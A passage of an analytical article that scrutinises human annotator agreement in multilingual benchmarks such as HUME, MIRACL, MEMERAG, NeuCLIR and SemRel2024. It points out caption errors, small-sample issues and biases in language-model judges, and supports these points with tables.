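| Danish | 1 | 62.7 | 44.9–77.6 | 76.0 | not measured |
| English | 2 | 54.0 | 41.8–66.3 | 83.3 | 0.15 |

In their tables, El Assadi and colleagues report an ARI of 0.15 for agreement on this task, which they class as weak. This covers English only. They had no second annotator in Arabic, Danish or Russian, so they could not compare agreement across languages. Yet in a figure caption they describe agreement as moderate, with an ARI of 0.42, and say it varied across languages "depending on cultural context and sentence complexity".

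The V-measures vary by language, but culture is an unlikely reason. Arabic scored highest and English lowest, the opposite of what we would expect if cultural distance from the four English speakers who chose the topics lowered the scores. The English sentences do not seem unusually hard to sort either, since the best embedding model did better in English than in the other three languages.

Differences between annotators are a better explanation. The two people who sorted the English sentences scored 41.8 and 66.3 on the same sentences. That 24.5-point gap is larger than the 22-point gap between the Arabic and English scores. Counting only the higher English score would put English above Danish and just below Russian.

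The lower English score, 41.8, may also be close to chance. Randomly sorting 28 sentences into seven groups of four gives an average V-measure of about 40 if the gold standard also has seven topics of four. The annotators' groups were probably less regular, so the right baseline is uncertain, but with so few sentences, 41.8 is little evidence of skill at finding the gold topics. The annotator may still have sorted carefully, because someone can group sentences sensibly by country or tone and miss the topics. An ARI of 0.15 between the two annotators would fit that explanation.

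In the tables, the caption's figure of 0.42 belongs to a different dataset, which consists of Reddit posts. Several other captions also disagree with the tables.

| Dataset and figure | Caption | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| SIB-200, ARI | 0.42 | 0.15 (English only) |
| Reddit clustering, ARI | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Tweet sentiment, kappa | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| SICK-R similarity, correlation | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Robust04 reranking, correlation | 0.72 | 0.75 |
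| Emotion classification, best model | 87.1 | 75.4 |

El Assadi and colleagues used the same captions in their 2025 preprint and did not correct them in the final version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Most of the differences are small. The emotion figure matters more because the main text repeats it as evidence of "superhuman" performance. The 87.1 is Jasper's average over four English classification datasets. On emotion alone, the best model leads people by 30 points, not 41.

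### Wikipedia passages and news articles

Wikipedia reranking and STS22 also allow a comparison between languages. In Wikipedia reranking, the queries and passages differ between languages. STS22 consists of pairs of news articles, which the annotators scored for similarity.

| Task | Language | Annotators | People (interval) | Best embedding model | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
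| Wikipedia reranking | Danish | 1 | 91.4 (76.2–97.3) | 95.0 | 76.6–85.8 |
| Wikipedia reranking | Norwegian | 1 | 89.8 (74.1–96.4) | 92.3 | 62.6–79.6 |
| Wikipedia reranking | English | 2 | 82.4 (75.6–89.1) | 90.6 | 59.8–75.1 |
| STS22 | English | 2 | 78.4 (59.0–89.2) | 82.9 | 67.8–81.6 |
| STS22 | Arabic | 1 | 67.6 (41.7–83.3) | 40.9 | 35.3–57.1 |
| STS22 | Russian | 1 | 58.7 (28.8–78.2) | 69.5 | 51.3–78.6 |

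People scored nine points lower on Wikipedia reranking in English than in Danish. All nine language models also scored lower in English, as did 10 of the 13 embedding models. Models rarely score lower in English than in Danish, so the most likely cause is that the 30 English queries were harder. Without the models' scores, readers could easily have mistaken the gap between the Danish and English annotators for a difference between the people or their cultures.

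The moderate agreement on this dataset, a correlation of 0.64, comes from two people judging English passages for English queries. El Assadi and colleagues make another caption error by attributing it to "cross-lingual complexity".

The STS22 results are less uniform. Embedding models scored higher than the annotator in Russian but far lower in Arabic, and the two results need separate explanations.

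### What is wrong with STS22 in Russian

El Assadi and colleagues list the Russian part of STS22 among the datasets with low human agreement and recommend replacing it. However, only one person annotated it, so they could not measure agreement between annotators. The low figure they observed, 58.7, is the correlation between that person's scores and the gold scores.

El Assadi and colleagues describe two faults, the first of which is in the labels. Some pairs of articles have the top score of 4, which the researchers take to mean identical meaning, although one article has much more detail than the other. In a typical pair, one article reports that a company has published its earnings, and the other adds the amount and the reasons for it. The HUME annotator gave such pairs a 2 or a 3, and the researchers treat his scores as correct and the gold labels as mistaken.

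But the original STS22 annotators, who made the gold labels, were answering a different question. According to their public *Instructions*, they had to judge whether two articles cover the same substantive news story, using four answers from "Very Dissimilar" to "Very Similar". As a rule of thumb, two articles are very similar if at least half of the relevant content of each overlaps with the other. Under that rule, a five-sentence report and a ten-sentence report that repeats all of it get the top score. If the longer report had 20 sentences, only a quarter of it would overlap, and the rule would imply a lower score. Some of the Russian labels may therefore be wrong, but a high score isn't an error merely because one article has more detail.

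The language models' results are another reason to doubt that the annotator was right and the labels wrong. All nine models had the same instructions as he did, and eight came closer to the Russian gold scores, with Mistral Small reaching 78.6. The difference could still be due to chance, since the interval for his score runs from 28.8 to 78.2.

The second fault is in the text of the articles, which software extracted from web pages. It left in page numbers, advertisements and automatically generated lists of related stories, and sometimes cut sentences short. The original annotators instead opened each article through a link, or through an archived copy if the link was dead, and were instructed to ignore advertisements. A gold score that is right for the page they read can therefore be wrong for the text that a model receives. This fault seems more serious than the first, because better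 guidelines would not fix it.

MTEB's maintainers have fixed some of the problems. The file history of *sts22-crosslingual-sts* shows that they removed empty texts. MTEB's copy now has 265 Russian pairs, compared with 287 in the original evaluation set. The notes on version 1.1 of MTEB's *Russian* benchmark mention replacements for only two datasets, both for retrieval.

### The human lead in Arabic

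People beat every embedding model in only 4 of the 26 cases: sentiment in Arabic, Russian and Norwegian, and STS22 in Arabic. HUME attributes these leads to cultural and contextual knowledge that models lack, and argues that more training data alone will not supply it. But in Russian and Norwegian, the best model's sentiment score is within the interval around the annotator's score. The evidence for a cultural gap therefore comes mainly from two Arabic tasks, which have 70 items in total and one annotator each.

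On Arabic sentiment, the annotator matched 38 of 40 gold labels, a score of 95.0. GPT-5 mini also scored 95.0, and the weakest of the nine language models scored 85.5, while the best of the 13 embedding models scored 77.5. Cultural knowledge could plausibly help with this task, for instance in recognising irony or a phrase that is polite in form but hostile in use. If the task needs such knowledge, the language models learned enough of it in training. Either way, the result shows a weakness of the 13 embedding models and is not evidence of a limit on what models can learn from more data.

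Results on Arabic STS22 look similar, although the annotator kept a lead, scoring 67.6 against 57.1 for GPT-5 and 40.9 for the best embedding model. Eight of the nine language models beat every embedding model. GPT-5 closes about three-fifths of the gap between the best embedding model and the annotator, which suggests that most of the gap comes from the embedding models. Some of them did very badly. For example, e5-mistral, third overall, scored 16.0 in Arabic and 63.0 in Russian on the same kind of news pairs. It scored 74.5 on Arabic sentiment, so it can handle Arabic to some extent.

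The sample is too small to tell how much of the remaining gap is real. The best model's score of 40.9 falls just below the annotator's interval, which starts at 41.7, so El Assadi and colleagues count the difference as significant. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in the annotator's score, and the model's score is also uncertain because it comes from the same 30 pairs. If the two correlations were independent, their difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2. A test that accounted for the shared pairs would probably be somewhat more sensitive. GPT-5's score is well inside the annotator's interval.

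Faulty gold labels are a weaker explanation for this lead, because random errors in the labels would lower the annotator's score as well as the models'. Faulty text could explain the lead, however. If the Arabic articles contain the same leftover menus and advertisements as the Russian ones, a person can skip them, but an embedding model turns the whole text into one list of numbers, so two unrelated articles from the same website might get similar numbers. This remains a guess, because El Assadi and colleagues published a review of the faults in the Russian pairs but not of those in the Arabic pairs.

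Showing a cultural effect would require a different study. Researchers could mark in advance which pairs call for regional knowledge and check whether people's lead over the models is concentrated in those pairs. They could also compare an Arabic speaker who knows the countries in the news with an equally fluent one who does not. El Assadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not fully explain why people and models differ.

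### Does low agreement mark a bad dataset?

HUME's broadest claim is that, in English, models outscore people by the most where the two annotators agree least. El Assadi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.82 on their conference slide. They infer that "superhuman" scores on such datasets come from reproducing quirks in the labels, and therefore propose that benchmark builders rewrite or remove any dataset where annotator agreement is below a kappa of 0.4 or a correlation of 0.6.

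Some of that correlation follows from arithmetic. When two annotators choose different labels for an item, at least one of them must differ from the gold label. If they disagree on a share d of the items, their average accuracy can be at most 1 − d/2. On the English sentiment data they disagreed on 15 of 40 texts, so their average could not exceed about 81%. This limit doesn't apply to a model, so low agreement tends to produce a model lead whether the labels are bad or the annotators are careless.

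(The same arithmetic exposes a problem with the tweet data. The two annotators disagreed on 17 of 45 tweets, which caps their average at 81.1, but the reported human score is 84.4. Either that score is not their average or one of the figures is wrong.)

The correlation also mixes three measures, because El Assadi and colleagues use kappa for classification, ARI for clustering and rank correlations for the rest. An ARI of 0.4 does not mean the same as a rank correlation of 0.4. Clustering has two of the lowest agreement figures and three of the four largest model leads, so it contributes heavily to the −0.82. People also had to decide for themselves how many groups to make in the clustering task.

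The language models help tell whether the labels are bad or the annotators are unreliable. A language model that had not learned a dataset's conventions should have trouble matching its labels if they were arbitrary. The table shows all the English classification datasets and the two similarity datasets closest to the cut-off.

| English dataset | Agreement | Passes the cut-off | People | Best embedding model | Nine language models |
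|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | kappa 0.39 | no | 45.8 | 75.4 | 29.2–43.1 |
| Sentiment | kappa 0.24 | no | 77.5 | 95.5 | 93.0–100 |
| STSBenchmark | correlation 0.58 | no | 80.4 | 90.9 | 82.9–89.7 |
| Tweet sentiment | kappa 0.41 | yes | 84.4 | 90.9 | 65.6–75.6 |
| Toxic comments | kappa 0.55 | yes | 73.3 | 86.7 | 60.0–75.6 |
| SICK-R | correlation 0.63 | yes | 82.7 | 94.1 | 57.3–72.9 |

The emotion task fits the claim well. Annotators had to choose one of six emotions for each short post, but many posts express several. Some gold labels also look plainly wrong. For example, one post is labelled joy although its writer feels cheated because they support the family while someone else plays video games for hours. People and language models both matched fewer than half the labels. The best embedding model matched three-quarters, presumably because its classifier had learned the dataset's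 labelling patterns from other examples.

Annotators agreed even less on English sentiment, but the labels seem to be fine. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini matched all 40 labels, and the weakest language model matched 93%. The models might have memorised the labels, which are public, but the emotion labels are public too and memorisation did not help with those. The simplest explanation is that the texts had fairly clear answers and at least one annotator often got them wrong. Annotators who worked alone in Arabic, Norwegian and Russian matched between 85% and 95% of the sentiment labels in those languages, though on different texts. Removing the English dataset for low agreement would mean rejecting it because of the annotators' mistakes.

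STSBenchmark looks like a milder case of the same problem. All nine language models came closer to its gold scores than people did. At 0.58 it fails the proposed cut-off, yet El Assadi and colleagues name it as an example of a reliable, high-agreement dataset, a group for which they require a correlation above 0.7. They recommend replacing emotion, the clustering of research papers, and STS22 in Russian, but only emotion fails the rule as written. The rule doesn't cover the clustering of papers because it has no threshold for ARI, and STS22 in Russian has no agreement figure.

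For the papers, on which the two annotators agreed no better than chance, the recommendation may still be reasonable. A paper that trains a model on sound and video together could belong with computer vision, audio or machine learning, and the task doesn't specify which. Two careful people can therefore choose different sorting principles and agree only at chance level. The gold classes follow the categories of the repository the papers came from, which is one of several legitimate principles. Annotators who were told which principle to follow might agree much more on the same 30 papers.

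HUME's samples are also too small to apply cut-offs at 0.4 and 0.6 reliably. Emotion fails with a kappa of 0.39 and tweet sentiment passes with 0.41, but each has fewer than 50 items, and their 95% intervals are both roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The interval is about 0.36 to 0.74 for STSBenchmark and 0.40 to 0.79 for SICK-R, which passes. Different items or a different pair of annotators could reverse any of these results.

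A cut-off would also miss faults unrelated to agreement. For example, MTEB's *STSBenchmark.v2* removes sentence pairs that appeared more than once in the test data or also appeared in another part of the dataset, and annotators could agree perfectly on such pairs. Where people disagree because a text has two plausible readings, deleting the dataset removes the variation that Plank wants benchmarks to keep. El Assadi and colleagues accept that some disagreement is natural, and suggest that future benchmarks could preserve it instead of reducing it to one gold label. That would take more than two annotators per item in English and more than one in every other language.

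## MIRACL and MEMERAG, where relevance is judged in many languages

A multilingual search benchmark can pair queries with passages in the same language, such as Thai with Thai or Finnish with Finnish, so that each annotator needs to know only one language. If the benchmark is cross-lingual, such as when it pairs English queries with Persian documents, annotators have to understand both languages.

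The Wikipedia reranking task in HUME, on which people scored higher in Danish than in English, is of the first kind, because each query is in the same language as its passages. Enevoldsen and colleagues built the task for MMTEB from Wikipedia articles in each language. A language model wrote a question about one passage, and that passage was labelled relevant because the question came from it. Any other passage counts as wrong, even if it answers the question.

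### How MIRACL collected its judgements

*MIRACL* (Zhang, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) relied on people instead. Native speakers of 18 languages, including Arabic and Yoruba, made 726,000 relevance judgements for 78,000 queries. The researchers interviewed, trained and paid 31 annotators rather than using crowdworkers, and the work took more than 10,000 hours.

An annotator first read the opening 100 words of a random Wikipedia article and wrote a question that those words prompted but did not answer. Annotators wrote their questions in batches before they saw any search results. (For 11 of the languages, many queries came from an earlier dataset, Mr. TyDi.)

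Three retrieval systems then searched Wikipedia in that language. BM25, a decades-old method, scores passages by the words they share with the query. The other two, mDPR and mColBERT, are neural systems that compare embeddings, and both were trained to search using English examples. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each system's scores to between 0 and 1, averaged them, and showed the ten passages with the highest averages to annotators, who marked each one as relevant or not.

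This procedure avoids translation, but the queries and the encyclopaedias differ from one language to the next. A model may score higher in Finnish than in Telugu only because the Finnish questions were easier.

### One judgement per passage

Only one annotator labelled each query-passage pair in MIRACL. Zhang and colleagues considered this a better use of limited money than collecting several judgements on fewer queries. As a check, they hired a second group of native speakers to independently relabel a random sample. On average, the two groups agreed on more than 80% of the pairs.

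That is raw agreement, averaged over all the languages, and its meaning depends on what share of the passages were relevant. If both groups called half the passages relevant, 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. If they called one in five relevant, it would give 0.38. The average could also include one language with 95% agreement and another with 65%, so MIRACL provides no evidence on whether agreement about relevance varies between languages.

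With 31 annotators for 18 languages, at least five languages had only one annotator each, assuming that nobody worked in two. The gold labels in those languages therefore reflect one person's threshold for relevance, and Zhang and colleagues found that this threshold varies between people. They examined five pairs per language and traced the disagreements to mistakes and to passages that were on the subject but did not quite answer the question. The original annotators tended to reject such passages, while the reviewers tended to accept them.

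A strict annotator labels fewer passages in a language as relevant, which changes every model's score in that language. It is still reasonable to compare models within the language, since they are all scored against the same labels, but much less safe to compare scores between Yoruba and German, because one annotator's strictness would look like a difference between the languages.

### Queries that nothing answered

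Annotators sometimes found no relevant passage among the ten. Zhang and colleagues dropped those queries from MIRACL, and *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) released them as part of a second dataset, NoMIRACL. The table combines the two datasets for five languages in which all the queries were new.

| Language | Wikipedia articles | Queries kept | Queries with no relevant passage | Share lost |
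|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,669,181 | 4,325 | 556 | 11% |
| German | 2,651,352 | 1,017 | 389 | 28% |
| Persian | 857,827 | 4,215 | 1,728 | 29% |
| Chinese | 1,246,389 | 2,625 | 2,466 | 48% |
| Yoruba | 33,094 | 407 | 3,814 | 90% |

Yoruba probably lost so many queries largely because its Wikipedia is small. Zhang and colleagues searched it interactively and still could not find the size of a tennis court. But size does not explain why German lost more than twice the share of queries that Spanish did, or why Chinese lost nearly half. The annotators may have written more specific questions or judged more strictly in German and Chinese, or the retrieval systems may have missed the right passages. Even on the remaining queries, BM25 scored lower in Chinese than in any of the other 17 languages.

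Some queries failed because they asked about events more recent than the passages. Annotators worked in 2022, but for the languages taken from Mr. TyDi, including English, they judged passages from a copy of Wikipedia made in early 2019. For example, one English query in NoMIRACL asks who won the Abel Prize, a mathematics award, in 2022.

The remaining queries are those for which three systems available in 2022 found a relevant passage. In Yoruba, about one in ten queries remain, and these may well be the easy ones.

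### Passages that nobody judged

MIRACL's English Wikipedia corpus has almost 33 million passages, and annotators judged about ten per query. If a model returns a passage that wasn't judged, the scoring counts it as not relevant. This is usually right, but it penalises a model for finding a relevant passage that the earlier systems missed.

MIRACL's main measure is nDCG@10, which gives a relevant passage at rank i a credit of 1/log₂(i + 1). The credit is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.50 for third. The score is the sum of the credits in the top ten divided by the total for a perfect ranking.

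Suppose annotators have judged passages A and B relevant to a query but haven't judged C, which also answers it. An older system returns A and B first and does not return C. A newer one returns C first, then A and B.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| C unjudged | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| C judged relevant | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The better system scores lower until somebody reads C. MIRACL improves on Mr. TyDi in this respect. Mr. TyDi took relevant passages only from the top Wikipedia article in a Google search, so for the question "Which is the largest marine animal?" it missed relevant passages in other articles.

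The results of Zhang and colleagues' baselines may still show some of this bias. Their best system not trained on MIRACL combined BM25 and mDPR, two of the three systems used to choose the passages. It averaged 0.566 on nDCG@10, against 0.441 for mColBERT, the third. Combining different systems usually helps, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. mContriever, which was not used to choose the passages, found more of the known relevant passages in its top 100 than mColBERT did (85% against 83%), yet scored slightly lower on nDCG@10, at 0.431. Either unjudged relevant passages in its top ten or poor ordering could explain this, and only further judgements could distinguish the two.

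Judging more passages reduces the problem. *NeuCLIRTech* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,962 judgements on 110 queries about Chinese technical documents. That is about 327 per query, compared with 9 in MIRACL.

Researchers can also test for the bias by removing the documents that only one team's systems found and scoring those systems again. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track*, did this for a competition with 172 sets of results from 12 teams. They used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings before and after the removal. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. It was 0.98 for their main measure, so about one pair in a hundred swapped.

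That is reassuring for systems like those that took part. But Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues (2022) warn in *HC4* that the results of such tests may not hold for new technology. Passages chosen with older methods had systematic gaps when researchers used them to evaluate neural systems. The same could now be true of MIRACL, because both of its neural systems build on multilingual BERT, a language model released in 2018.

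### MEMERAG, where relevance means something else

Many products now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from passages found by search. Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) built *MEMERAG* from MIRACL questions in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. Five language models answered the questions from up to five passages, and native speakers judged the answers sentence by sentence.

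MEMERAG's annotators marked a sentence as relevant if it bore on the question, regardless of what was in the passages. They marked it as faithful if the passages supported it, without relying on their own knowledge of the world. MIRACL's annotators made a different judgement, which was whether a passage answers a query. High agreement on relevance in MEMERAG therefore does not show that MIRACL's relevance labels are reliable.

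Each language had 250 questions. Three annotators judged the answers to ten of them and one annotator judged the rest, so the agreement figures are based on 13 to 31 sentences per language. Cruz Blandón and colleagues later had five annotators judge every sentence in a larger set. In the table below, both columns for each measure give Gwet's AC1.

| Language | Sentences, first and larger set | Relevance | Faithfulness, coarse | Faithfulness, fine |
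|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13, 226 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.83 | 0.63, 0.41 |
| German | 31, 272 | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.84, 0.75 | 0.47, 0.47 |
| Spanish | 20, 276 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.30, 0.39 |
| French | 23, 370 | 0.93, 0.99 | 0.89, 0.72 | 0.58, 0.53 |
| Hindi | 17, 208 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.89, 0.91 | 0.18, 0.33 |

The differences in relevance in the first set are tiny. Fleiss' kappa for French was 0.63, well below the AC1 of 0.93, because nearly all the sentences were relevant. Both figures are consistent with the three annotators disagreeing on just two of the 23 sentences. The German figures are also consistent with two disputed sentences.

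The perfect English score is even weaker evidence. Only about 2% of all the English sentences were irrelevant, so there is roughly a three-in-four chance that the 13 sentences included none. Three people could agree perfectly on such a sample by calling every sentence relevant. The larger set is better evidence that people agree on whether a sentence bears on the question.

### How much of the faithfulness gap was noise?

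Coarse faithfulness labels record only whether the passages support a sentence. The fine labels also give the reason, such as "direct paraphrase", "logical conclusion" or "adds new information". In the first set, agreement on the fine labels ranged from 0.18 in Hindi to 0.63 in English, a gap that could easily be mistaken for a cultural or linguistic difference.

With so few sentences, each of those figures could be off by 0.15 to 0.2. The true margin may be wider, because the sentences came from only ten answers per language and one confusing answer can produce several disputed sentences. If all five languages had the same underlying agreement, noise would typically put the highest and lowest figures about 0.2 apart. The observed gap was 0.45, so noise probably explains a good part of it but not all.

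In the larger set, the gap shrank to 0.20. English fell and Hindi rose, as one would expect if chance had pushed both away from the middle. French replaced English as the highest, and Hindi was still the lowest. With more than 200 sentences and five annotators, sampling error falls to about 0.05, so the difference between French and Hindi is too large to be due to the choice of sentences alone.

The two sets also differed in other ways. Most of the questions were new, and Cruz Blandón and colleagues removed the label "challenging to determine", which forced annotators to choose one of the other labels. Removing it can't have mattered much in French, where annotators had used it for only 0.2% of sentences in the main dataset. Yet coarse agreement in French fell from 0.89 to 0.72, so new questions or additional annotators are more likely causes.

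Annotators in different languages may have used the fine labels differently. English annotators called 41% of sentences logical conclusions and 9% direct paraphrases, compared with 6% and 41% in Hindi. Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute such differences to the questions and to how accurate the models were in each language. The differences may also be partly because a sentence that rewords a passage and draws a small inference fits both labels, and a team of annotators can settle on either.

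Instructions affected agreement more than language did. In an English pilot, annotators' agreement on faithfulness was only 0.45. It rose to 0.81 after the researchers replaced a list of error types with a step-by-step flow chart and held further rounds of calibration. That 0.36 gain is almost twice the gap between the highest and lowest languages on coarse faithfulness in the larger set. In the main annotation, a language model also highlighted sentences in the passages that might support the answer. This saves time, but some of the agreement may come from annotators seeing the same highlights.

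### Judging documents in another language

HC4 and NeuCLIR test cross-lingual retrieval, with English queries and news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. In both, annotators read the articles in the original language and imagined they were gathering material for a report. They rated an article very valuable if its information belonged in the report's opening paragraph and somewhat valuable if it belonged further down. Articles useful only for a footnote did not count as relevant.

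For HC4, Lawrie and colleagues recruited bilingual annotators, most of them native English speakers, so they were usually reading the documents in their second language. One annotator judged each topic, and one or two others repeated a few topics as a check. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69 for Chinese (five topics), 0.40 for Persian (four topics) and 0.33 for Russian (three topics).

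NeuCLIR is part of TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. In 2022, a second NIST annotator rejudged 12 Chinese, 8 Persian and 8 Russian topics. Cohen's kappa on whether a document was relevant was 0.56 for Chinese, 0.15 for Persian and 0.54 for Russian. The order of Persian and Russian was the reverse of that in the other collection, although both collections used the same three languages, the same kind of news and nearly the same definition of relevance. The choice of annotators and topics would explain this reversal better than a lasting difference between Persian and Russian readers.

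The published counts show what lies behind the NeuCLIR figures. The last column is calculated from them.

| Language | Documents judged twice | Relevant: first annotator | Relevant: second annotator | Relevant: both | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9,143 | 637 | 396 | 300 | 95% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Persian | 5,969 | 90 | 47 | 11 | 98% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Russian | 6,074 | 356 | 325 | 193 | 95% | 0.54 | 0.95 |

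Persian has the lowest kappa and the highest AC1. Almost all the Persian documents were irrelevant, and the annotators agreed on nearly all of those. But of the 126 documents that at least one annotator called relevant, both chose only 11, or 9%, compared with about 40% in Chinese and Russian. For a search benchmark, kappa is the more informative measure here.

Even so, this disagreement had a limited effect on the ranking of systems. Lawrie and colleagues scored the NeuCLIR systems with each annotator's labels in turn. On the main measure, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.83 in Chinese, 0.78 in Russian and 0.65 in Persian. A tau of 0.65 means that about one pair of systems in six changed order. They conclude that the ranking may not change much with a different annotator, and note that having so few topics also adds random variation. Their conclusion is fair for telling strong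 systems from weak ones, but less reliable for comparing two Persian systems with similar scores.

Disagreement within a language appeared again in later rounds. *Overview of the TREC 2023 NeuCLIR Track* (2024) describes topics where NIST annotators rejected several documents that the organisers had found relevant, probably because the two groups defined relevance differently. The organisers changed the imagined task for the technical documents in the 2024 round. According to *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), annotators imagined writing the background section of a scientific paper and decided from each abstract whether they would read the full paper. They judged topics they had created themselves, so they knew what they were looking for.

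NeuCLIR repeats some queries across languages, which keeps the information need the same, but these queries are not ideal for studying cultural differences because the annotators and documents also change. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), which combines several years of the competition, explains that a query judged in all three languages had three different annotators. A 2022 topic on corruption during the building of Russia's Vostochny spaceport was among the easiest in Russian but had no relevant documents in Chinese. This difference reflects what newspapers in each language covered, so it is not evidence of how their readers judge relevance.

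### Language models as judges

Native annotators are expensive and, for many languages, hard to find, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. MEMERAG is a benchmark for testing such judges. Cruz Blandón and colleagues had four models decide whether each sentence was faithful and compared the results with the human labels. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported sentences a judge accepts and the share of unsupported sentences it rejects, so guessing would score 50.

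| Judge | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68.4 | 73.6 | 69.8 | 73.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 62.5 | 76.8 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 62.6 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 60.3 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 |

Three of the four judges did worst in English, and three did best in Hindi. This is probably because the English sentences were harder to judge, since so many involved a logical conclusion, and not because the judges understood Hindi better. In the French data, GPT-4o mini correctly accepted 93% of direct paraphrases but only 80% of logical conclusions.

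In the same breakdown, it missed about 40% of the unsupported French sentences. It was worst at noticing shifts of nuance, such as a change in how certain a claim is, and caught only 27% of them. The judges did considerably better when their instructions included the annotation guidelines, which explained how annotators had defined faithfulness. GPT-4o mini's average over the five languages rose from 59.7 to 71.6, so some of its earlier errors had evidently come from using a different definition.

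NoMIRACL shows a more troubling inconsistency. Thakur and colleagues gave models a query with its ten passages and asked whether any passage answered the query. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on up to 250 queries of each kind per language.

| Language | Said yes when no passage was relevant | Said no when a passage was relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 64% | 6% |
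| Japanese | 52% | 18% |
| English | 19% | 42% |
| Swahili | 4% | 81% |
| Yoruba | 2% | 92% |

The model labelled passages as relevant for most Chinese queries and as not relevant for nearly all Yoruba ones. If it were used as an annotator, anyone who saw only its labels might conclude that relevant passages are plentiful in the Chinese Wikipedia and almost absent from the Yoruba one. Truncation may have caused some of the errors. The researchers cut each passage to 375 tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text, and this could have removed the answer. Many models need more tokens for the same content in languages that were rare in their training data.

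GPT-4 struck the best balance of the eleven models tested. All the judges in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are much more capable, so these error rates should not be assumed to apply to them. Each judge's strictness still needs checking in every language, which requires labels from native speakers. A few hundred labels per language, with several annotators on each item, would reveal a bias as large as the one in Yoruba.

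The questions in MIRACL and MEMERAG are not parallel across languages, so neither dataset can show whether a model judges the same item the same way in different languages. Even perfect consistency would not show that models can replace native annotators, because a model could apply an English speaker's idea of relevance in every language.

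## SemRel2024 and XSTS, where native speakers score closeness of meaning

Closeness of meaning comes in degrees, so annotators using a five-point scale can differ in how strictly they apply every score, whereas those who judged relevance could differ only in where they drew the line between relevant and not relevant. Scores from a strict panel and a lenient one are therefore not comparable.

Researchers have tried two remedies for differences in how strictly groups use a rating scale. Ousidhoum, Muhammad and colleagues (2024), in *SemRel2024*, asked native speakers of 13 languages to compare sentence pairs with each other instead of rating them on a scale. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, kept a scale, called XSTS, and measured how strictly each group used it.

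### Picking the most and least related pair

SemRel2024 covers relatedness, which is broader than similarity. "I caught a cold" and "I hope you feel better soon" clearly belong together, so they are related even though their meanings differ.

Annotators see four sentence pairs at a time and pick the pair whose sentences are closest in meaning and the pair whose sentences are farthest apart. This method is called best-worst scaling. The table shows a practice set from the annotators' guidelines with its model answers. The tallies in the last two columns are invented to show how a score builds up.

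| Pair | What the two sentences are about | Answer in this set | Picks as most and least, out of 16 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Characters in Narnia; reading through the Narnia books | neither | 4 and 2 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Wondering why a woman won't ask the speaker out; getting a girl to like you | neither | 2 and 3 | 0.47 |
| 3 | People sitting on grass by a building; a group resting on a grassy hill | most related | 10 and 0 | 0.81 |
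| 4 | Feeding mice to someone's snakes; offering cash and coupons | least related | 0 and 13 | 0.09 |

The two picks determine five of the six possible comparisons in the set. Pair 3 ranks above the other three, and pairs 1 and 2 rank above pair 4. Only the order of pairs 1 and 2 remains unknown, and other sets help to determine it. Ousidhoum and colleagues made twice as many sets as there were sentence pairs, so each pair appeared in about eight sets. Two annotators judged each set, which gave about 16 answers for each pair.

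A pair's raw score is the share of answers naming it most related minus the share naming it least related. For pair 3 this is 10/16 − 0/16, or 0.63. Adding 1 and halving the result gives 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Annotators can't be lenient under this method, because they have to name one "most" and one "least" in every set. But scores can only be compared within a language. Each answer adds one point and takes one away, so the average score is about 0.5 in every language, however related the sentences are. An Indonesian pair about two villages that each have four schools scored 0.83, and a Hindi pair about the spread of the coronavirus scored 0.72. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the Indonesian sentences are closer in meaning, or that Indonesians see more connections between sentences.

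### Reliability from 0.64 to 0.96

Ousidhoum and colleagues checked how stable the scores were by computing split-half reliability over 1,000 random splits of the answers. The table gives the figures for the test sets. "Shared words" means the researchers paired sentences that had words in common, and "adjacent" means one sentence followed the other in the original text.

| Language | Reliability | Annotators per set | Main sources | Pairing methods |
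|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 0.96 | 2–3 | news | shared words, similar, adjacent, paraphrase, random |
| Telugu | 0.96 | 4 | news | shared words, similar, adjacent, paraphrase, random |
| Hindi | 0.94 | 4 | news | shared words, similar, adjacent, paraphrase, random |
| Amharic | 0.90 | 4 | news | shared words, similar, random, hand-picked |
| Standard Arabic | 0.86 | 2–3 | TED talk subtitles | shared words, adjacent, random, hand-picked |
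| Afrikaans | 0.85 | 2 | news, blogs, reviews, recipes | shared words, random, hand-picked |
| English | 0.80 | 2–4 | Wikipedia, book reviews, other | shared words, similar, adjacent, paraphrase, random |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.77 | 2 | news headlines | shared words |
| Hausa | 0.74 | 2–4 | news | shared words |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.74 | 2 | news | shared words |
| Spanish | 0.70 | 2–4 | news, film reviews, older datasets | shared words, similar, adjacent |
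| Indonesian | 0.68 | 2 | news, Wikipedia | shared words |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.64 | 2 | conversation, YouTube comments | shared words, adjacent, random, hand-picked |

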